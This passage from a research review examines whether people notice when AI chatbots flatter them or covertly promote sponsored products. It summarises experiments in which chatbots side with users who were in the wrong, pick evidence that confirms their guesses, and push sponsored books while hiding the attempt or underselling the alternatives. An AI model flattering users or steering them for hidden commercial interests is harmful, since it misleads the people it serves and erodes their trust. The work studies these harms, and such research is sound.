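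Reading about an autonomous Corion also made people see AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment. The effect appeared in both later experiments that varied autonomy, but it was very small in the last and largest one. Sentience raised perceived harm in only one of three experiments. Autonomy never changed support for banning advanced AI, and the results for sentience were inconsistent.

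Even a vivid story about a machine with its own will made people only slightly warier of AI. This wariness was about AI as a whole, including its effects on future generations. Pauketat and colleagues didn't measure whether people trusted Corion or would rely on its answers.

"Autonomous" in these experiments also meant independent of other people. An assistant without autonomy does what somebody set it up to do, so a user worried about commercial steering has more reason to ask who set it up. Participants rated how much Corion controlled itself, but the researchers didn't ask them who else might control it.

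Most descriptions of AI are less explicit and suggest a mind only through word choice. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording affects how people see AI. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages of published articles about language models or recommendation systems, edited to use either humanlike or mechanical language. For example, a remark that nobody fully understands the systems referred to "how they think" in the humanlike version and "the mechanisms behind them" in the mechanical one.

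Before and after reading, participants answered questions about topics such as who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans could lose control of it. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favored no meaningful difference between articles that used words like "think" and articles that didn't. The remaining measure was inconclusive. One sitting was enough to change people's views, however, because another 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI came away with a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The topic of the articles evidently mattered more than the kind of language they used.

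Hou and colleagues didn't ask about intentions, trust or reliance, but they cite an experiment by Inie and colleagues (2024) in which humanlike wording had no effect on people's trust in AI systems.

Some of the mechanical wording also reminded readers that people were using the systems. The humanlike text described recommendation systems as influencing what people buy, while the mechanical text described companies as using the systems to influence them. Yet readers of the mechanical version didn't shift more of the responsibility for AI's harms to developers than readers of the humanlike version did. In the hiring study by Bigman and colleagues, by contrast, people saw more prejudice in an algorithm after learning that its maker was hostile to women. Information about what a particular company wants can change how people see its product, but a passing mention of companies may be too vague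 to have that effect.

### Seeing a mind and taking its advice

If seeing more of a mind in an AI makes people warier, those who see the most should be the least willing to take its advice. Garvey and colleagues' finding that people see stronger intentions in a humanlike robot makes this plausible. But people may also value a mind in an adviser, since a person who thinks and understands usually gives better advice than one who doesn't.

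Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested how these beliefs relate to what people do. They asked 410 Americans 40 questions each about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had done the task earlier, and it was right about 62% of the time. Participants switched 58% of the time when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

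In a separate task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT is and how capable it is of 20 mental states. The mental state ratings fell into two groups, intelligence (which included planning and deciding) and experience (which included pleasure and resentment). People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice considerably more often, while those who thought it more capable of experience took it slightly less often. Ratings of consciousness were barely correlated with taking advice (−0.10), and the data were strong evidence against a positive relationship.

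Chen and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with Theta. For each additional point people gave language models for cognitive capacities, their odds of agreeing with Theta were about 18% higher. Ratings of emotional capacities, which included having intentions, had no detectable relation to agreement.

Whether seeing more mind in an AI makes people warier therefore depends on the kind of mind they see. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT relied on it slightly less, which fits with wariness, and Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI with emotions to be biased or unpredictable. But people who thought ChatGPT could plan and decide, abilities closer to having a motive, relied on it more. They apparently took these abilities as a sign of competence and not as a reason to question its aims.

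These are correlations, so they can't show that the beliefs caused the behavior. The task also gave participants little reason to think about motives, because nobody profits from a wrong answer about Colombia's population. Colombatto and colleagues expect that feelings could matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health. Neither study measured belief in intentions by itself. Colombatto and colleagues left intentions off their list, and Chen and colleagues averaged them with other capacities in this analysis.

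The results are also a reason to be cautious about the 2023 chatbot experiment, which relied on ratings. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take its advice more often. Ratings of an AI's motives can also change more than people's willingness to use it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), exposing a chatbot's manipulative tactics reduced belief in its good intentions more than it reduced how much people intended to rely on its advice.

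### Whether "it is only a machine" protects people

On this evidence, thinking of a chatbot as only a machine mostly makes people neither safer nor more vulnerable. The machine video did not change overall reliance on Theta, and mechanical wording hardly affected opinions. One reason may be that people already see almost no intentions in language models, so hearing that there are none tells them little new.

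For others, the effect probably depends on what they would otherwise believe. In the 2023 experiment with GPT-3, people who read that the chatbot had no motives gave ratings between those of the other two groups. A lonely user convinced that a companion chatbot loves them might therefore become more careful after hearing that it is only a machine. A traveler who correctly suspects a booking site's chatbot of pushing expensive tickets might become less careful.

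How people interpret the phrase probably also matters. They have a reason to look for errors if they think it means that the chatbot produces likely text without checking whether it makes sense, and a reason not to if they think it means that the chatbot calculates impartially. In either case, they haven't learned whether a company gave the chatbot instructions, so they are no better prepared for commercial steering.

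Whether the phrase exposes people to harm is largely untested. None of the experiments that varied how people pictured an AI then gave them advice slanted in somebody's interest and counted how many noticed. The test with Theta came closest, but Theta's errors favored nobody. Warnings about a chatbot's motives might work better than descriptions of its nature, but in the 2023 experiment, more than half of the people who read such a warning didn't believe it.

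## Whether people notice flattery

Researchers who study chatbot flattery usually slant a chatbot's answers in the user's favor and measure how people respond. They rarely ask what people think the AI wants, so their experiments provide more evidence about whether flattery works than about why people miss it.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 language models with people. Some of their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the community had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Across all the material tested, some of which involved lying or forging a signature, the models approved of users' actions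 49% more often than people did.

They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' actions as justified and others' as unjustified. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologizing.

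The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after flattery than after criticism.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

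People in the live chat knew their own conflict well and had had time to form an opinion about it, yet one conversation still made a full point's difference to how right they felt. Flattery also affected what they wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received criticism, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

The tone of the reply made no difference to either rating, so people weren't just responding to friendliness. A more likely reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

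Participants trusted the flattering adviser more. They rated its competence 6 to 8% higher and its moral trustworthiness, which covered whether it was truthful and genuine, 6 to 9% higher. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again. Someone who suspected flattery would presumably have rated the adviser as less genuine, so most participants either didn't suspect it or didn't mind, though Cheng and colleagues didn't ask which.

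The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may have come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants were probably in the right, and for them the supportive chatbot happened to give the better answer.

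### The same flattery from a person

If talking to a machine makes people less wary, flattery should work better from an AI than from a person. Cheng and colleagues tested this in the experiment with 801 people. They told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. An AI had written all of the replies, and the wording was the same under both labels.

People rated the supposed human's moral trustworthiness about 1.1 points higher than the AI's, on a scale that ran to 7, and rated the human's competence and the quality of the reply about 0.6 points higher. But flattery was about equally effective from either source, since the label made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

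This result counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because people did not give the AI extra credit for honesty and its flattery did not influence them more. It also suggests that a general distrust of AI offers little protection, since people who trusted the adviser less were no less influenced by its flattery. Landes and colleagues found the same combination of lower trust and equal influence in moral dilemmas.

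However, the label may not have changed what participants believed about motives. The supposed human was a stranger commenting on somebody else's conflict and had no more reason to flatter than a chatbot did. People might have been more suspicious of a friend who wanted to keep the peace, or an employee who wanted a promotion. To test whether the belief that AI has no motives keeps people from noticing flattery, researchers would have to compare the AI with a person who has an obvious motive to flatter.

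The experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the two labels. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, flattery's effect on how much people felt they were in the right could have differed by about half a point, a third of the whole effect, without the researchers detecting it.

This is also not quite the direct test Maynard proposed, because Cheng and colleagues measured how much the flattery influenced people but not whether anyone recognized it.

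### People who think the adviser is objective

Participants in the same experiment also rated how objective the adviser was, and flattery had a stronger effect on those who rated the adviser more objective. The extra effect was 0.72 points on feeling in the right and 0.52 points on willingness to make amends, compared with overall effects of about 1.5 and 1.0 points.

The hypothesis predicts this result, because people who think an adviser is impartial should be more likely to trust its approval than people who think it is trying to please them. Cheng and colleagues connect the result to the misconception that machines are more objective than people, which is part of the machine heuristic.

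But they measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so it may not be the cause. Participants who found the flattering reply convincing could have concluded that its writer was objective. People who are easily persuaded may also rate advisers generously. And since half of the participants thought the adviser was human, the result concerns how people see advisers in general, not only machines. In a better test, researchers would tell some participants that the adviser is impartial and others that it tends to side with whoever is asking, then give everyone the same flattery.

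Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, report that participants wrote that the flattering AI was "objective", "fair" and "free from bias". People who had used the critical AI used such words about equally often. Neither chatbot in the live chat was weighing the facts impartially, because the researchers had told one to approve of whatever the user had done and the other to disapprove of it.

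That makes it less likely that flattery itself creates an impression of objectivity. The flattery didn't weaken the impression either, which people seem to have brought with them or formed from something the two chatbots had in common, such as fluent and well-organized answers.

### Rating flattery when asked

People easily recognize flattery when researchers ask them about it directly. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring it. In two of the paper's studies, with 586 participants in all, each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery".

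In the first of these studies, the flattering chatbot scored 4.09 on average and the challenging one 2.70. Based on the spread of the ratings, I roughly estimate that a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In the second study, which used new conversations, the figure was about 87%. Readers had no second conversation to compare, so the lack of a comparison can't be the only reason that people miss flattery.

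Recognizing flattery on a questionnaire is much easier than noticing it while using a chatbot. Respondents get the idea that the chatbot might be flattering somebody from the questionnaire, while a user would have to think of it alone. They were judging praise for a stranger's ideas, which they had no reason to want to believe. They also had nothing else to do, whereas a user is usually trying to solve a problem. Everyone who fills in a questionnaire gives a rating, even people who would never have thought of flattery themselves. The difference in scores shows that the conversations contained enough evidence for an attentive reader to recognize flattery, but not that a user would have looked for it.

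In interviews by Shi and colleagues, half of the participants recognized flattery. These interviews fell somewhere in between because the interviewer asked about manipulation in general.

Rehani and colleagues also found that trust in a chatbot was related differently to the three parts of sycophancy their questionnaire measures: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (fawning and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers who saw more obsequiousness in a chatbot trusted it less, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in the two studies. Those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust (−0.01 and 0.02), although it slants answers most directly.

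So people may be wary of a chatbot that fawns but not of one that agrees with everything. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites a compatible experiment by Sun and Wang, in which a chatbot that agreed without flattering gained trust. A developer could make a chatbot seem more honest by removing the compliments and leaving the agreement, but its answers would be just as slanted.

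### Noticing it without a prompt

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied conditions closer to ordinary use in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two faulty programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on the same language model, but the researchers had instructed one to support whatever the student believed, including mistakes. They didn't tell the students that the chatbots differed.

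Students did much worse with the agreeable chatbot. They achieved on average 5% of the possible improvement in a program's performance, which was not clearly better than nothing, compared with 49% with the other chatbot. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a mistaken idea, received code unrelated to the real fault, and spent several rounds trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

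At the end, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the two chatbots. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot only confirming their ideas. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 had noticed none. With so few students, the true share who would notice sycophancy could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The question also gave them a hint by inviting them to compare the chatbots.

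Some of the students' ratings favored the less agreeable chatbot. They said it gave them more alternative ideas, and they felt more engaged with it and thought their program had improved more. But they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable. They apparently sensed that the session with the less agreeable chatbot went better, but didn't conclude that the more agreeable one was worse.

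Several students blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the agreeable chatbot had been less useful because their own questions were uninformed. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Both explanations are partly true, since the chatbot was building on what the students said. But someone who blames themselves for bad advice has no reason to suspect the adviser.

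Knowing that chatbots flatter didn't help much either. Twelve of the 24 students told the interviewers that they had seen real chatbots contradict themselves to agree with a user. Four of these 12 noticed the sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other 12. The numbers are tiny, but they don't suggest that general awareness of sycophancy helps people notice it. One student pointed out that wrong information is easy to identify in a field one knows well, but wasn't in this task. Ignorance of the subject explains these students' failure to notice at least as well as a belief about the chatbot's motives, which Bo and colleagues didn't ask about.

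Many people outside the laboratory notice when chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community devoted to ChatGPT. The simplest sign users reported was stock praise, such as calling an ordinary question "fantastic". Others tested the chatbot by proposing a business idea they knew to be bad, pretending to be somebody else, asking the same question with the opposite slant, or giving the same request to a rival chatbot.

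These tests work because they give the user something to compare the answer with, which a single conversation doesn't, but a user has to be suspicious already to try them. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy. People who never noticed flattery would not have written about it, so the study shows how people detect flattery but not how many do.

Some of these users had also thought about motives. Many believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable to keep people using it and paying for it. Others attributed the flattery to training on human ratings, or to users who reward it. ChatGPT's encouragement had made one user sure that a project would succeed, but the user lost all confidence in the project when people began to say that the chatbot was designed to please. The praise had not changed, but the user no longer took it as an opinion about the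 project, which resembles the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright described.

People who notice flattery don't always reject it, however. Some users knew that ChatGPT was validating them and valued it, especially if they were isolated or recovering from trauma. Others learned to skip the compliments and read the rest, but they would still miss a slant in it.

### Disagreement stands out

People seem to examine a chatbot more critically when it disagrees with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of the same language model with different instructions. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-focused version ended up with the right one 82% of the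 time, the version with no special instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic one 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day work week should become standard. They rated it from 1 to 5 for respect, satisfaction and trust. The accuracy-minded version scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lowest for satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary version for trust (3.73 compared with 4.26). The sycophantic versions scored about the same as the ordinary one on all three measures.

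Participants therefore saw no difference in trustworthiness between an assistant that usually kept to the right answer under pressure and one that almost always abandoned it. They had little chance to notice one, because they were discussing matters of opinion and the accuracy test was separate. The low ratings for the accuracy-minded version don't prove that people dislike accuracy. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so its tone may have lowered the ratings.

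The versions also differed less in their effect on what people thought and did than in how much people liked them. About 37% of discussions changed a participant's opinion rating, with no clear difference between versions. In a separate study, 198 people used the assistants to improve an email, and the finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports larger effects in three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. After brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves more intelligent and empathetic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes the researchers' conclusion that people show a "preference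 for and blindness to sycophantic AI".

The theory of vigilance could explain this blindness without involving beliefs about AI. According to Sperber and colleagues, a listener checks a message against what they already believe and looks more closely at the source when the two conflict. A chatbot that agrees with the user doesn't prompt this closer look. People would then miss flattery from humans as well as machines, which fits the result Cheng and colleagues got when they changed the label.

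### How agreeable evidence misleads a careful reasoner

A person doesn't have to be vain to be misled by an agreeable chatbot. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what would happen to an ideal reasoner who has no wish to be right and ignores compliments. The reasoner follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

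new belief in h ∝ (probability of the evidence if h is true) × (old belief in h)

Here h is a hypothesis and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the evidence is a fair sample of the world, the reasoner's beliefs move toward the truth as more evidence accumulates. A sycophantic chatbot instead produces evidence that would be typical if the user's belief were true. A user who takes this for a fair sample will grow more confident in the belief, although the evidence only reflects what they told the chatbot.

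Suppose a user is trying to discover the rule that generates sets of three numbers, and has seen 2, 4, 6. The user thinks there is a 50% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 50% chance that it is just "even numbers". The real rule is "even numbers", and one in ten sets of even numbers happens to go up by two (an invented figure).

The user guesses "going up by two", and the agreeable chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. Such a set is ten times more likely under the user's guess than under the real rule, so the user's confidence in the guess rises from 50% to 91%, and then to 99% after a second set of the same kind. If the chatbot had picked sets of even numbers at random, the first one would have had a 90% chance of refuting the guess.

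Batista and Griffiths prove that, on average, a population of such users learns nothing. In the example, half of the users would start by guessing "going up by two" and become 91% confident in that rule. The other half would guess "even numbers" and receive random sets of even numbers. Nine in ten of them would rule out "going up by two", and the remaining one in ten would happen to see a set that fits it and become 91% confident in it, so the average belief in this half would be 9%. Across both halves, the average belief in the wrong rule would stay at 50%, even though the chatbot had made most users more certain.

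The result depends on the user assuming that the evidence is a fair sample. Someone who suspected that the chatbot chose examples to please them would give those examples less weight. Believing that an AI has no motives could therefore do harm as the hypothesis proposes, by removing the reason for suspicion. But a user could also assume the sample is fair without thinking about motives at all, and the mathematics is the same either way.

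To test the analysis, Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play this game with a chatbot. The real rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sets.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
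|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the chatbot without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses, and they too grew more confident. People who saw random numbers found the rule five times as often, and most of the others in that group came to doubt their guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which numbers to show. Of that group, 11.8% found the rule, so the praise doesn't seem to have caused the harm. The harm came from the choice of examples, which is much harder to notice than praise.

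The task was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so they had little reason to be wary. Batista and Griffiths also didn't measure whether anyone suspected the chatbot of choosing convenient examples. The experiment confirms that evidence that agrees with people's beliefs misleads them as the model predicts, but it doesn't show why they accept such evidence as fair.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds suspicious users to a model of this kind. These simulated users know that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, so they estimate the rate from its answers as they go along. They spiral into a false belief much less often than users who suspect nothing, but some still do. Spiraling becomes less common once the rate of sycophancy passes about 60%, because the users soon detect it and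 grow skeptical. This means a moderately sycophantic chatbot can be more dangerous to suspicious users than an extremely sycophantic one.

In these simulations, even vague suspicion protects an ideal reasoner, which supports one part of the hypothesis. Real people may use it less well. The students who had seen chatbots flatter before had the same kind of vague suspicion, and most of them still missed the flattery.

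### Smaller effects on decisions

An ordinary sycophantic chatbot may do less harm than these results suggest, because such a chatbot usually also provides some useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked with a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding, and others decided without one.

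The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It tended to agree with participants and flatter them, and 62% of the considerations it raised favored their initial leaning. Yet people who talked with it moved away from their leanings. The gap between those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. People also made slightly smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further toward their initial leanings.

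Still, when the researchers told the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the benefit practically disappeared. But even this more sycophantic version didn't make choices more extreme than they were without a chatbot. This is probably because an answer in which 62% or even 77% of the points favor the user still includes some that don't, and those may be the ones the user hadn't thought of. In the number game, a chatbot that chose only fitting examples showed people nothing that went against their guess.

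Unlike Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this one compared chatbot advice with no advice, so it is better evidence of how chatbots affect decisions overall. But few people's self-image depends on a tax estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm where identity or ego is involved, and they cite the work on politics and personal conflicts as signs of this. They also point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some of the models instructed to agree or disagree.

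Participants may have faintly noticed the extra flattery. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot only 0.07 points less useful than the ordinary one on a five-point scale, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may automatically discount an agreeable tone, as employers discount good grades from a school that gives everyone an A. People could then guard against flattery without consciously noticing it, but the experiment didn't test this.

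After the tasks, participants said what they saw as AI's drawbacks. Those who mentioned sycophancy or flattery had responded to the ordinary chatbot the same way as those who didn't. They may have discounted its agreement no more than the others did, or everyone may already have been discounting it.

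## Whether people notice paid promotion

Paid promotion should be easier to notice than flattery because people have no particular wish to believe an advertisement, and somebody obviously profits from it. People also have years of experience with advertising, so their persuasion knowledge ought to help when a chatbot is selling something, as long as they think of that possibility.

### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

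Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether people notice paid promotion in January and February 2026. In the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose a book to receive from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page. Others asked a chatbot, which found five books for each request. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models.

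The software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books suited the reader no better or worse than the rest. Somebody unaffected by the promotion would therefore choose one about 20% of the time. Only one of the five groups, each with about 400 people, knew about the sponsorship.

| Condition | How the system promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy |
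|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | Listed them first in the search results | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with the usual catalog description | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Urged people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | Urged people to choose them, after a warning and with "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
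| Concealed persuasion | Urged people to choose them while hiding the attempt | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, whether people were searching or chatting. But people chose a sponsored book more than twice as often when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them as when it used the catalog's description.

The five models were about equally persuasive, whereas in the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, some models followed the booking site's suggestion much more often than others. The instructions may explain the difference. Salvi and colleagues ordered the models to "strongly nudge" people toward sponsored books and, in the two conditions with undisclosed persuasion, added that participants had agreed to be deceived. A model that would disregard a mild suggestion might follow a direct order that comes with a justification.

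### Underselling the other books

The researchers also analyzed how the chatbots described each book. In the chat persuasion condition, the chatbots used exaggerated praise 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and linked a book to the reader's tastes 65 points more often. Positive claims that contradicted the catalog were only 3 points more common for sponsored books, so the promotion seldom relied on false statements.

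They also played down the other books. Caveats and discouraging remarks were 55 points more common in descriptions of those books than in descriptions of sponsored ones, and flat, minimal descriptions were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

This underselling predicted people's choices better than the praise did. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives or given them perfunctory descriptions. This is only a correlation. The chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation, so a participant who was already leaning toward the sponsored book may have prompted the chatbot to dismiss the rest. Nearly every sponsored book got exaggerated praise, so the analysis had little chance of showing whether praise mattered.

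If underselling does work, it helps explain why people miss the promotion. Shoppers can spot a gushing description, but they can't easily tell that a lukewarm description of an unfamiliar book is unfair unless they already know something about the book or see how a neutral adviser described it.

When the researchers told the chatbots to avoid suspicion and keep the descriptions similar in length, the sponsored books' descriptions were 29 words longer than the others, down from 67. The gap in flat descriptions nearly disappeared. Fewer people then chose a sponsored book, but the share was still about 14 points higher than with chat placement. In this version, 14.6% of people noticed any bias, which was not clearly different from the 10.7% who reported bias when the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone. A seller who wants to stay hidden therefore loses some influence but can keep much of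 it.

### What counted as noticing

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then saw every book the system had recommended to them and selected the ones it seemed to favor. Detection accuracy is the share of the selected books that were sponsored, and everyone who said no scored zero. Someone who selected two books, one of them sponsored, would score 50%. The 17.9% for chat persuasion is therefore an average score and not exactly the share of people who caught the promotion.

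In the chat persuasion condition, 78% of people reported no bias. Those who did report bias could usually tell where it was, and 80% of the books they selected as promoted were sponsored. In the search condition, people who reported bias were right about only 24% of the books they selected, close to the 20% they would get by guessing. Like Ben in the earlier example, they seem to have suspected bias without being able to tell which results were sponsored.

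If chat placement counts as the case without sales talk, the shares of people who noticed bias give a sensitivity of roughly 0.48 for open persuasion, 0.19 for concealed persuasion and 0.99 for persuasion with labels. Participants who saw no labels were worse at telling a chatbot that was selling from one that wasn't than Anna in the earlier example, whose sensitivity was 0.80.

Because of how the question was worded, the answers probably understate how much people noticed. In the label condition, participants had read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label. Yet 60% of them answered that they had noticed no bias. Many of them probably saw the labels but didn't think of sponsorship as "bias", since it's unlikely that so many missed both the warning and the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest something similar. People in the other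 conditions may likewise have noticed that the chatbot was pushy but considered that normal for a shop.

Even so, the chatbot must have steered at least 12% of participants without their noticing. Open persuasion increased the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 points compared with chat placement, while 22% of participants noticed any bias. That minimum applies if everyone who noticed was also persuaded.

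Noticing may not have helped much either. The warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias by almost 18 percentage points, but lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by only about 6. That drop could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a slight increase to a fall of about 13 points. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the researchers ran the label condition at least two weeks after the one without labels, with a new group of people. The labels may have helped a little, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

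### After the researchers explained

Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment to everyone, told them which books were sponsored, and let them decide again.

The share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions, by 3.2 points with chat placement, and by 1.2 points with search, where the change was small enough to be chance. These shares include the majority who had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. Of the roughly 460 people in the persuasion conditions who had first kept their book, 73, or about one in six, switched to the dollar.

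Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created real conviction, since people valued the books as much after a sales pitch as without one, and most stood by their choice when they learned the truth. But about two-thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book, although the catalog's average price was $7.40, so most evidently didn't care much which book they got. Sperber and colleagues argued that people make little effort to check what doesn't matter to them, so these participants might have been more careful with their own money. On the other hand, a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could make the persuasion more effective.

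People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who hadn't. The group that saw labels already knew which books were sponsored, so the explanation must have added something. Perhaps they hadn't realized that the chatbot's arguments, and not just a book's position on the screen, were part of the promotion. They could also have been reacting to the researchers' description of the experiment as a study of manipulation.

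### Whether the belief about motives was responsible

The experiments did not measure the belief that AI has no motives. Before the task, participants rated statements about how much they trusted AI recommendations and whether they worried that AI influenced them more than they realized, but none about what a chatbot or the company behind it might want. The people who missed the promotion may have thought the chatbot had nothing to gain, or they may not have thought about it.

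The most relevant comparison is between search placement and chat placement, because the promotion was nearly the same and only the format differed. The two groups reported bias about equally often, and detection accuracy was lowest in ordinary search, where people have seen paid results for decades. If talking to a chatbot made people less wary, fewer of them should have noticed the promotion in chat. The chat format therefore can't be the whole reason people miss promotion.

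The belief that AI has no motives could still be part of the reason people miss paid promotion. There was so little to notice in either condition that the detection rates could hardly have differed. A search engine is also a machine, and people may think of it as impartial too, so the comparison can't show whether they are less suspicious of machines than of human booksellers.

One result suggests that many participants had not ruled out a motive, though at least some needed obvious evidence before they thought the chatbot was selling something. The share who noticed bias doubled when the chatbot began to push certain books, and these people mostly identified which ones. The fully trusting listener in the earlier worked example could never have noticed the bias.

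### Brands inside ordinary answers

People expect to hear about products when they are shopping, but they may react differently when a brand appears in a cover letter. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that promoted products, without real sponsors, while it helped people with everyday tasks. The system identified the topic of the conversation, picked a matching product and built a profile of the user from earlier messages. It then instructed the model, either GPT-3.5 or the more capable GPT-4o, to mention the product favorably where it fit.

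The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a review, planning an event and drafting a job application. Roughly a third used a version without ads, a third used one with hidden ads, and the rest used one that put a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer containing an ad. Advertised products appeared nearly eight times in an average conversation.

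Between 67% and 88% of participants noticed that the chatbot with ads had mentioned products or brands, depending on the version. Fewer recognized these mentions as advertising. Some assumed the chatbot had named LinkedIn or Coursera, a site for online courses, because they were popular and reliable. Others mistook product links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced.

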